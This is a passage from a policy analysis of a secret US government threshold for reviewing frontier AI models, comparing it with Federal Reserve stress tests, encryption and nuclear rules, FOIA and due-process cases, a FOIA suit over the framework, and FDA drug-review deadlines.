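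AI thresholds will probably go out of date quickly, as encryption key-length limits did, rather than slowly, like truck-bomb threat descriptions. The NRC revised its threat description twice in about 25 years, and a bomb of a given size does the same damage as it did before. The 40-bit encryption limit was obsolete in three years because computing got cheaper and people found better ways to use it. Both changes are happening faster with AI models. Because the encryption limit was public, a student could prove that it no longer worked. If the NSA's benchmarks go out of date, only people inside the process can show it.

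The chemical error occurred while DHS was ranking thousands of sites with a formula and self-reported data. The NSA can test each AI model directly and give it far more attention, but with only a handful of models, examiners have little chance to spot a pattern that would reveal a similar error. If a fault made a practice network impossible to break into, every model would appear safe. A developer whose model wrongly escaped review would also have no reason to report it, whereas chemical plants had a reason to complain about being ranked too high.

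The dispute over the design basis threat closely parallels the case of the 2026 framework, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited jointly before it was final. Consultation was reasonable in both cases, because companies know what a safeguard costs and whether it will work. The NRC's later reform would be easy to copy and would not require publishing any tests. The officials who write the tests would record their own assessment first, and different officials would then hear the companies' objections. An auditor could compare the first assessment with the later document to see what had changed.

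Most of what the public knows about the nuclear and chemical cases comes from auditors who could see the confidential material and publish a public version of their findings. As Hickok pointed out, the 2026 order gives GAO no role. Congress could still ask for such an audit, though the NSA may be harder to audit than DHS was.

The encryption, nuclear and chemical cases cannot show whether companies would volunteer for a secret review. Exporters and nuclear plant operators needed a licence, and chemical companies faced penalties if they ignored the rules. Companies accepted confidential criteria partly because they could not lawfully refuse, whereas AI developers can decline review under Executive Order 14409.

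## Bank stress tests: a long dispute over secret models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept part of its bank stress test secret for more than a decade because it expected banks to exploit whatever they learned. People make the same argument for hiding an AI threshold, whereas secrecy in encryption, nuclear and chemical regulation was mainly for national security. In October 2025 the Fed reversed its policy and published the models, over one governor's objections.

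### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The first stress test took place in 2009, when investors no longer trusted large banks' accounts of their own losses. Michael Barr (2025), then a Treasury official and now a Fed governor, recalls in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that officials examined 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten raised private capital within six months. Congress made the test a regular exercise in 2010.

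Each year the Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Staff put the scenario and each bank's data through 21 models, which project the bank's capital over nine quarters. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the basic formula for most types of loan:

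loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

Since 2020 the Fed has used the result to set a "stress capital buffer" for each bank, on top of other capital requirements. The buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends

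The minimum is 2.5%. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

Take a bank with $400 billion in risk-weighted assets and $48 billion in capital, a ratio of 12%. It has lent $100 billion to companies. The Fed's model projects that 10% of these loans will default and that the bank will lose 40% of each, a loss of $4 billion. The bank's other losses exceed its revenue by $8 billion, so its capital falls by $12 billion in all, to 9%. It plans to pay $2 billion in dividends, or 0.5%:

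buffer = 12% − 9% + 0.5% = 3.5%, or $14 billion

The next year, the Fed revises its model, raising the share of a loan lost in a default from 40% to 50%. Projected losses on the same loans rise to $5 billion, the lowest capital ratio falls to 8.75%, and the buffer rises to 3.75%, or $15 billion. Leaving taxes aside, each extra dollar of projected loss adds a dollar to the requirement. For most of the test's history, a bank could see the $1 billion increase but could not look up the loss rate that caused it.

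### What the Fed published and what it withheld

| Part of the test | Until 2018 | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Final version by mid-February | The same | Draft for comment, then final version |
| Loss models | General description | Also some equations, key variables and sample loss rates | Equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and alternatives |
| Results for each bank | Published | Published | Published |

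The scoring method was the main part of the threshold that the Fed kept secret. Banks knew the scenario and the buffer's formula and 2.5% minimum, but not the coefficients the Fed used to translate a rise in unemployment into a loss on a particular loan.

In 2019 the Fed narrowed the gap by releasing loss rates for groups of similar loans and for made-up loan portfolios that resembled real ones. It began with corporate loans and credit cards, which together made up about half of the loan losses projected in the previous year's test (Federal Reserve, 2019). Banks still could not see their own projected losses from operational risks such as fraud and cyberattacks, because the Fed published only the total for all banks. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), a legal filing by five business groups, operational risk accounted for 22% of all projected losses in 2024.

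During a review that began in 2015, some people asked the Federal Reserve to give banks more information privately, but it refused. Its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) cites an established practice of telling banks only what the public could also learn about the test. The secrecy therefore gave no bank an advantage over another, unlike the selective briefings on the AI framework in 2026.

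### The Fed's reasons and the banks' reply

The Fed gave two main reasons for withholding the rest. First, as in Leitner and Williams' model, a bank could use the details to improve its result without becoming safer. Suppose the corporate loans in the example are split equally between two types, and the Fed's model assumes a 30% loss in a default for the first type and 50% for the second. If the bank replaces the second type with the first, its projected loss and its requirement both fall by $1 billion, even though it thinks the two types are equally risky.

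The second reason was the risk to the banking system as a whole. If every bank bought the assets with the lowest projected losses, a shock to those assets would hit all of them at once. Banks might also copy the Fed's model instead of building their own ("model monoculture"), and they would then all miss the same risks.

The banks complained most about volatility. In their complaint, they cited an estimate that changes to the models and the scenario in 2022 raised the average buffer by 0.4 percentage points, although banks' portfolios had become no riskier. Another estimate put the effect on just three of the largest banks at $55 billion. In 2024, buffers rose by at least 0.7 points at nearly a third of banks, and by more than two points at three of them. Because banks could not predict these changes, they held extra capital that they might otherwise have lent.

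Most of these figures come from the banks' own trade groups, and some volatility is legitimate, since a bank's risks do change. The best evidence that the models were part of the problem is a 2019 study by Bank Policy Institute economists, which compared year-to-year changes in capital requirements under the Fed's models and the banks' own, using the same scenarios. The correlation between the two sets of changes was only 25%, and the Fed's figures moved about twice as much. This doesn't show which models were right, and banks have a reason to build models that give low and steady losses.

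The business groups also objected that nobody outside the Fed could comment on the models before they took effect, and that banks could hardly appeal against a standard they had not seen. Appeals rarely succeeded, though Goldman Sachs won one in 2024.

The groups argued that a bank that adjusts to a published standard is complying with it, not gaming it, and that any trick that works reveals a fault in the model, which publication would help to fix. The first argument is too generous to the banks, because no model of a future recession is accurate enough for a better score always to mean less risk. The second depends on who comments on the model. Barr predicts a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. Academics and investors don't have this motive, but they have less reason to spend months reading the documentation.

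### Did banks learn the hidden models?

Banks could study the published results without seeing the equations. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both tests, so a bank could have made a good guess at its 2014 loss from its 2013 loss. One reason, according to American Banker's *The Fed stress tests have become too predictable*, was that the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had both stabilised.

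This is compatible with the complaints about volatility. Suppose one bank's projected loss rises from 6.0% to 6.3% of its loans and another's falls from 3.0% to 2.8%. The two years' losses are closely correlated because the first bank is much riskier in both. But to plan its dividends, each bank needs to predict the small change in its own loss, and the high correlation doesn't help much with that.

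Banks also appear to have gamed the tests while the models were still secret. Barr says that in the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They gave little protection because they were short-term, and renewing them as a recession approached would have been ruinously expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr uses the episode to argue against disclosure, but it is equally good evidence that secrecy failed to prevent gaming, since banks needed to know only that the Fed would test them against a deep recession.

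A 2019 study by Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed, which the Federal Reserve cites, found that the largest banks' portfolios had become more similar since the stress tests began. Banks with poor results tended to move their holdings closer to those of banks that had done well. The tests may not be the only cause, because other rules introduced after the crisis may have pushed banks in the same direction.

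Opponents of disclosure cite the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Before the financial crisis, their regulator used a stress test with a fully public model, which missed the risks that led the government to take over both companies in 2008. Barr blames a formulaic test that failed to keep up with those risks, but a secret model that nobody updated would have failed too. The case still counts against publication if consulting the public makes officials slower to revise a model, as Barr expects at the Fed.

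A decade after the 2009 stress test, the Fed concluded that publishing projected losses for individual banks had increased confidence. Before the test, many analysts had wrongly predicted that publication would destabilise the financial system.

### The lawsuit and the reversal

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, but the five business groups sued the next day in a federal court in Ohio. They accepted the buffer itself but wanted the Fed to open the models and scenarios to comment in time for the 2026 test. They said they could not wait because the deadline for challenging some of the older rules was in February. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (*Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

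The groups asked the court to rule by 31 October 2025, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment*. On 24 October the Fed published full documentation of the models and proposed to consult the public every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It acknowledged that disclosure could encourage gaming and monoculture and make the test slower to adapt, but judged that the benefits justified these risks.

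The proposal also included two defences against gaming that do not require secret models. The Fed would test banks on their balance sheets as of 30 September, before it published the draft scenario, so that banks could not rearrange their holdings in response. For part of the test of banks with large trading operations, the Fed could choose any date in the previous year, instead of one within a five-month window. This second defence applies Lazear's point about hidden speed traps, since a bank would have to keep its trading risks down all year.

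Barr (2025), who voted against the proposals, complained in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Fed had released the models before asking whether it should, and could not take them back. He also said the Fed had not tried to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital. He thought the tests had already begun to weaken, because changes to the credit, market and operational-risk models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

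In February 2026 the Fed froze all the buffers until 2027 so it could first correct the models in response to comments. Barr dissented again. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the freeze an early sign of the stagnation he had predicted, because it left banks with outdated requirements. The 2026 test went ahead without affecting those requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that all 32 banks stayed above the minimum after $708 billion in projected loan losses.

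The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely follow the proposals. From 2028 the Fed will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects the changes together to cut year-to-year volatility by about half without much effect on total capital (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

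Averaging alone could account for that reduction. If a bank's result jumps by two points and stays there, an averaged buffer rises by one point in the first year and one in the second, which halves the largest annual change. The Fed could have averaged the results without disclosing any equations, so the expected fall in volatility is weak evidence for publishing them. Publication does have other advantages, such as letting outsiders look for errors.

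Barr cast the only vote against, warning that the test would lack credibility. According to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow. He thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. The bank groups welcomed the rules. No bank has yet had a buffer calculated from the revised models, so there are no data on whether publishing the models increases gaming.

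### Lessons for AI thresholds

Hiding a scoring method protects a test less when the same firms take a similar test every year. Banks could estimate their losses from past results and buy hedges against a familiar kind of recession, but they could not plan for the smaller changes that determined their capital buffers.

AI developers would find it harder to learn a hidden test this way. The Fed tests about 30 banks, often every year, and has long records of how loans perform in a downturn. Each AI review concerns a new model that may be much more capable than the last, so old scores predict the next one poorly. A secret benchmark could therefore stay unpredictable for longer than the Fed's models did. But without a track record, officials would also find it harder to tell whether the benchmark measures danger correctly, which strengthens the case for letting qualified outsiders check it.

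A small error also has different consequences. In the stress test, a slightly higher projected loss means a slightly higher buffer, unless the bank is at the 2.5% minimum. An AI model is either covered or not, so a small scoring error near the cut-off can trigger or prevent a review of up to 30 days. Banks, unlike AI developers, also can't decline to be tested.

Barr's alternative may be more useful for AI than full secrecy or full publication. He would keep the models confidential but stop using them to set binding requirements. A published rule would set the buffers, and supervisors would use the secret test to look for hidden weaknesses. They would impose extra capital on a particular bank only in exceptional cases. The AI equivalent would be to use De Mooy's public screen as the rule and the classified benchmarks only to guide the review. A published rule fits individual firms less closely,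 a drawback Barr concedes in his plan for banks.

The Fed's consultation procedure, which allowed about three months for comments on its stress-test models, would be too slow for AI benchmarks. OpenAI submitted Astra for review within about two months of releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, so a three-month consultation that opened with GPT-5.6's release would have closed after Astra's submission. Rapid change does make later disclosure easier, though. The Fed revises its stress-test models gradually, so old ones reveal a good deal about current ones. An agency that replaced its AI test items with each generation of AI models could publish the old items with less risk, except for any that describe attacks that still work.

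## What courts have said about secret rules and unexplained designations

The business groups that sued the Federal Reserve objected to standards they could not read. US courts have heard versions of this complaint for half a century, though never about an AI threshold. Many of the cases rest on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. Others rest on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property.

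### An agency's "secret law"

In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court considered which internal memoranda an agency could withhold. The National Labor Relations Board rules on complaints against employers and unions, but only if its General Counsel agrees to bring the case. Regional offices sometimes asked the General Counsel's staff whether to bring a case, and the staff answered in memoranda. Sears, a retailer, requested the memoranda on a type of bargaining dispute. The agency refused, mainly under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal deliberation and legal advice.

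The Court held that the agency had to release memoranda telling a regional office to drop a complaint. Nobody could appeal that decision, so the memorandum ended the matter and counted as a final opinion. The agency could withhold memoranda telling the office to go ahead, because these only started a case that the Board would decide later and so counted as a lawyer's preparation. The Court reasoned that officials need privacy while they are deciding, but that the reasons they finally act on are the agency's working law, and Congress had passed FOIA partly to prevent secret agency law.

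On this reasoning, an NSA ruling that a model is not covered looks like the memoranda Sears won access to, because it closes the question. A ruling that a model is covered opens a review, so it looks more like the memoranda Sears was denied. But the decision concerned Exemption 5, and it does not give access to properly classified documents.

FOIA also requires agencies to publish their procedures, general policies and generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, even if no one requests them. If an agency fails to publish one of these, a person without "actual and timely notice" of it may not be "adversely affected" by it. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused welfare payments to Ramon Ruiz because he lived 15 miles outside his tribe's reservation. That restriction appeared only in an internal manual, and the Supreme Court held that the bureau could not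 use it against him.

Companies that officials briefed on the AI framework in August probably could not rely on this rule, because they have notice of the terms they heard. A company that officials never briefed could rely on the rule if it had suffered some harm under the framework, such as losing early access to a model because of criteria it had never seen. The company would still have to defeat the claim that the framework is classified, because the duty to publish doesn't extend to material that a FOIA exemption covers.

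### Secrecy to prevent evasion

Until 2011, agencies could use Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold rules that people might exploit. The exemption covers records about "internal personnel rules and practices", but after a 1981 appeals court decision several courts stretched it to other internal documents whose release could help someone get round the law.

Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked the Navy for maps and data showing how far the effects of an explosion at the base would reach. The Navy refused, saying that disclosure would endanger the base. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Milner. It held that "personnel", in the exemption the Navy relied on, refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, so the exemption did not cover the explosion maps and data. The justices accepted that the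 Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but said it had to find another exemption or ask Congress for one.

Fear of gaming is therefore not a sufficient legal reason to withhold a threshold from a FOIA requester, even if it is a good economic one. An agency could try Exemption 7, which protects law enforcement guidelines if disclosure might help people evade the law, but a voluntary software review is hard to describe as law enforcement. Classification is the more obvious choice. The Court mentioned it in *Milner* and noted that the government can generally classify a document even after someone has requested it. The decision probably leads agencies to classify material they would once have withheld as merely internal.

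### Reasons for a decision about one company or person

FOIA gives a company no special right to information about its own case, so a company that wants that information has to rely on due process. The leading due process decision in a national security case is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon near Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Neither the committee nor the president showed Ralls the evidence.

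The federal appeals court in Washington held that this violated due process. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges found they could still review the procedure. The court said that before losing its property, Ralls should have learned what officials proposed to do, seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The court did not require officials to reveal anything classified. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat.

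De Mooy's proposal to give developers written notice of the evidence against them, with narrow redactions, resembles what Ralls won. But it would give developers more than *Ralls* does, because *Ralls* requires disclosure only of unclassified evidence. There may be none if the case for covering a model consists entirely of results on classified benchmarks.

*Latif v. Holder* (2014) went somewhat further. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents had been unable to board flights and believed they were on the government's No Fly List. When they complained, officials sent letters that neither confirmed nor denied it. Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon found that this system carried a high risk of mistakes, because officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone and the traveller did not know what to rebut. She ordered the government to create a procedure for telling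 the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and giving them reasons they could respond to, for example in an unclassified summary of secret evidence.

That autumn the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. Its new procedure lets US citizens and permanent residents learn their status and usually some of the reasons for it. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court upheld the procedure for four of the original plaintiffs, although officials had withheld some of their reasons. *Latif* supports telling a developer that its model is covered and roughly why, but after *Kashem* the explanation can give little detail.

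### A designation with reasons that did not hold up

The closest of these precedents to an AI designation is *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), although it had little to do with secrecy. The council, a committee of US financial regulators, can designate a company whose collapse might threaten the financial system, which places the company under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2012 the council published the initial tests it would use to choose companies for a closer, confidential review. A company had to have at least $50 billion in assets and meet one of five other numerical thresholds. The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014. It gave the company a detailed explanation and published a shorter one.

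Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in March 2016. She read the guidance as committing the council to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. She found that the council had instead assumed MetLife was in distress and considered the effects, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It had also assumed that other firms would suffer large losses without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

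MetLife won in large part because it could compare the decision with published guidance. A developer could hardly make the same argument about the NSA's threshold, since there are no published criteria to compare it with. The case also shows why officials might prefer not to publish criteria. By October 2018, none of the four companies that the council had designated this way was still designated. Politics and changes in the companies' own businesses explain much of that, but the need to defend each decision in detail probably contributed too.

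In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic knew about the designation and could show how it had harmed the company, whereas a developer outside the AI framework may not know whether its model would be covered or what would follow if it were.

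### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic argument for public rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. In one of them, Rex writes a code, keeps it secret and uses it to decide his subjects' disputes. His subjects resent being judged by rules they can't know. For Fuller, law guides people's conduct through rules, which it can't do if the rules are hidden.

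Fuller knew that most people never read statutes, but he thought publication still mattered because the few who do influence how everyone else behaves. People can also criticise a published rule and notice when officials ignore it. These reasons apply fairly well to AI thresholds, where a handful of developers and perhaps a few hundred specialists would read the rule closely and the public would depend on them.

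Meir Dan-Cohen, a law professor, offered a partial reply in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He distinguished rules that tell the public how to behave from rules that tell officials how to decide, and imagined the two groups in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears only "do not steal", while officials hear what to do with a thief. One of his examples is duress, the defence available to someone who commits a crime under a serious threat. If everyone knew about the defence, some people might give in to threats too easily. With the rooms separated, the public hears that it must obey the law even under threat, and judges hear that they may excuse a person who could not reasonably have resisted.

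Dan-Cohen recognised that this separation can conflict with the ideal of the rule of law, and did not claim that it is always acceptable. His best-known examples involve hidden leniency, such as a defence of duress that a defendant discovers at trial. A developer that discovers its model is covered may instead have to postpone a launch.

Whether an AI threshold is a rule for the public or for officials depends on what it makes people do. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is clearly a rule for the public, because developers must notify the Commission when they pass it. The US threshold is harder to categorize. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* describes assessing models and choosing trusted partners as internal processes of government agencies. If that description is right, NSA staff use the threshold to sort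 models, and developers only have to ask for the result.

But developers also act on the answer. They use it to decide whether to submit a model, how to store it during the review and when to launch it, sometimes months ahead. The parts of the process are easier to classify than the whole. Test items and scoring methods are instructions to examiners, and a developer can make a safe model without them. The length of a review, the security terms and the consequences of refusing are rules for developers. The cut-off is both, because examiners use it to decide when to start a review and developers use it to predict whether they will face one. Dan-Cohen's distinction therefore helps to justify hiding the benchmarks, but it gives much less support for hiding the framework, which officials wrote for companies to follow.

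### The suit for the framework

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House said the framework was finished, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. It also asked for the participants, terms and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government software-flaw clearinghouse that had opened in July.

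The agencies had ten days to decide whether to expedite the records request. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) describes their replies. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office would not accept a request as an attachment and asked for the text to be pasted into an email. By 1 September, the other two agencies had not acknowledged the request, and no agency had produced a record.

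Protect Democracy sued that day in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and release the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that a later victory would be of little use because new models were already passing through the review, California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and Congress had to decide whether to renew an expiring law on which GOLD EAGLE depended.

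Within two weeks, the science office made its first release, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages showed little more than the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. On 15 September Protect Democracy dropped its request for a list of every company in the framework but kept its request for documents that identified trusted partners. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, according to The Information. The agreement probably made a ruling on the injunction less urgent.

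The cyber director's office sent the refusal of 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, without releasing any part of them. Bot Mutiny summarised the index:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
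| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy, and here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

In its index of withheld records, the government said that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. If so, companies propose their own customers and officials clear them, much as OpenAI described the release of GPT-5.6. The messages continued for almost seven weeks after the date on the framework, so officials were still clearing partners under the finished version. The government cited only the draft order on legal authority, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office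 of Legal Counsel. It listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

### How strong the exemptions look

Exemption 5 seems a weak basis for withholding the framework itself. *Sears* distinguishes deliberation from the resulting policy, and a finished document that companies are supposed to follow is policy. The exemption also covers only documents that stay within the government, and officials went through this one with several companies in August.

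The government can also argue under Exemption 5 that the framework is a presidential communication. This privilege can protect final documents as well as drafts, but it failed in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), where a judge in the same district court ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. Officials had circulated the directive widely inside the government, and the judge warned that keeping such instructions from the public would amount to governing by secret law. The AI framework has circulated more widely than that directive had, though a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

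Exemption 3 is also a doubtful basis for withholding the whole text. The 2015 Act protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. A description of how long a review lasts, or how a developer applies for one, is not information of that kind.

The government's best remaining argument is Exemption 1. Judges usually accept an agency's explanation of the danger if it is logical or plausible, and they rarely second-guess intelligence officials, but they do ask what a document would reveal. In a September 2025 case from the same court, about a letter from two senators, the judge wrote that the "driving inquiry" under Exemptions 1 and 3 was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). A paragraph on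 the NSA's benchmarks might do that, but it is harder to see how every sentence of a seven-page procedure for companies would. FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the rest.

### Did the framework's status change?

No public document records a decision to classify the framework. The August remark about unclassified material, which Axios reported in a story on the framework, suggests that the official considered the framework unclassified. But the official was unnamed and did not mention the framework by name, so a court would be unlikely to treat the remark as a formal acknowledgement.

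The August briefing is better evidence, and Protect Democracy cites the disclosure to companies as a sign that the framework was unclassified. The government's own letter, which says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, strengthens this point. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, top secret is for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage", and the next level down is for "serious damage". The letter's wording matches neither exactly but is closer to top secret. If the framework was top secret in August, everyone from the companies who saw it should have held a high clearance.

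They may have, or officials may have shown them a version without the sensitive passages. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reported that the White House argued parts of the evaluation had to stay secret because security tests could contain classified information. If so, the framework may always have included a few classified lines. That would reconcile the August remark with the October letter, but it would also make withholding all seven pages harder to justify.

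The other possibility is that officials classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. As *Milner* noted, this can be lawful. The 2009 order allows it only document by document, with the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official taking part. The order also forbids classifying anything to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. To win on Exemption 1, the government will normally have to give the court a sworn statement about the classification, which would probably show who made the decision and might show when. Until then, it is plausible but unproven that the framework's status changed between August and October.

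No ruling on any of the exemptions had come to light by early December.

### Why a voluntary framework is hard to challenge

A company can ask a court to strike down an ordinary regulation, but it usually has to show that the agency's action was "final". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court defined a final action as one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The NSA Director's choice of a threshold might well complete the decision-making. But if a developer is free to ignore the result, the government can argue that the choice has no legal consequences.

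Due process claims face a similar difficulty. Ralls had to sell its wind farms and the plaintiffs in *Latif* couldn't fly, but a developer that hands over a model under the framework has agreed to do so. The executive order also gives developers no enforceable rights. A developer would have a stronger claim if officials punished it for refusing, because it could then challenge the punishment, as Anthropic did with the supply-chain label.

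Courts sometimes treat a supposedly voluntary request as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and told them it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then followed up. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court found that it was suppressing books by intimidation. A developer could argue that a request for early access, made after the letter of 12 June had taken Anthropic's models off the market, was no more optional than the commission's requests. It would need evidence of a threat, and because *Bantam Books* was about free speech, it would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model counts as speech.

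The companies with the best evidence have little reason to sue. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer that sues over one review will probably need officials' goodwill in the next one. A smaller company that officials never briefed has less to lose by suing, but would struggle to show that it was harmed by a document it has not read.

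A FOIA suit avoids most of these obstacles because a requester does not have to show any injury beyond the refusal of its request. That helps explain why the main legal challenge to the framework has come from a nonprofit that makes no AI models. But a judge in a FOIA case can only order the release of the text, not decide whether the review is fair or lawful. The request also leaves out the classified thresholds, so the cut-off could stay secret even if the nonprofit wins everything it asked for.

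## Deadlines, single decision-makers and leaks: what studies and cases show

Other fields, mainly drug approval, monetary policy and terrorist watchlists, provide the evidence on whether officials had enough time to write the framework, whether one person should decide the threshold, and what a leak of the threshold would do. The framework's text would not provide that evidence even if it became public.

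Executive Order 14409 allows 60 days for setting the threshold and up to 30 days for examining each covered model. If officials rush the threshold, they may get it wrong for every model at once. A rushed review leads to a mistake about only one model, but examiners face the same time pressure with the next.

### Drug reviews close to a deadline

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted goals for how quickly it would decide on new drugs. The goal for priority drugs is six months. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and later ten.

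In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals were concentrated in the two months before drug-review deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those months as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals were so rare, though, that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

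The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted some corrections, replied that the FDA's records had errors too, and stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15% chance of severe safety problems later.

The FDA published its own count of 314 drugs and named the ones that had problems. A boxed warning is the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. The last row of the table combines the FDA's two lists, counting a drug once if it appears on both.

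| Later problem | Approved near a deadline (88 drugs) | Approved at other times (226 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) |

Drugs approved near a deadline did worse on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant. If timing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 19% of the time for withdrawals and about 40% of the time for warnings. The numbers could also easily change, because two of the 13 drugs in the last row are forms of the same antibiotic, Trovan.

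The FDA's count is too small to settle the dispute. If the true withdrawal rates were 5.7% and 2.7%, researchers would need about 700 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The FDA's list covers 13 years of approvals and has fewer than half that many drugs in total.

Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012, and FDA staff disagreed again. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that it contained clear data errors and ignored other differences between drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected both, they found no robust or significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. They were defending their own agency's reviews, but they deposited their material in a public archive.

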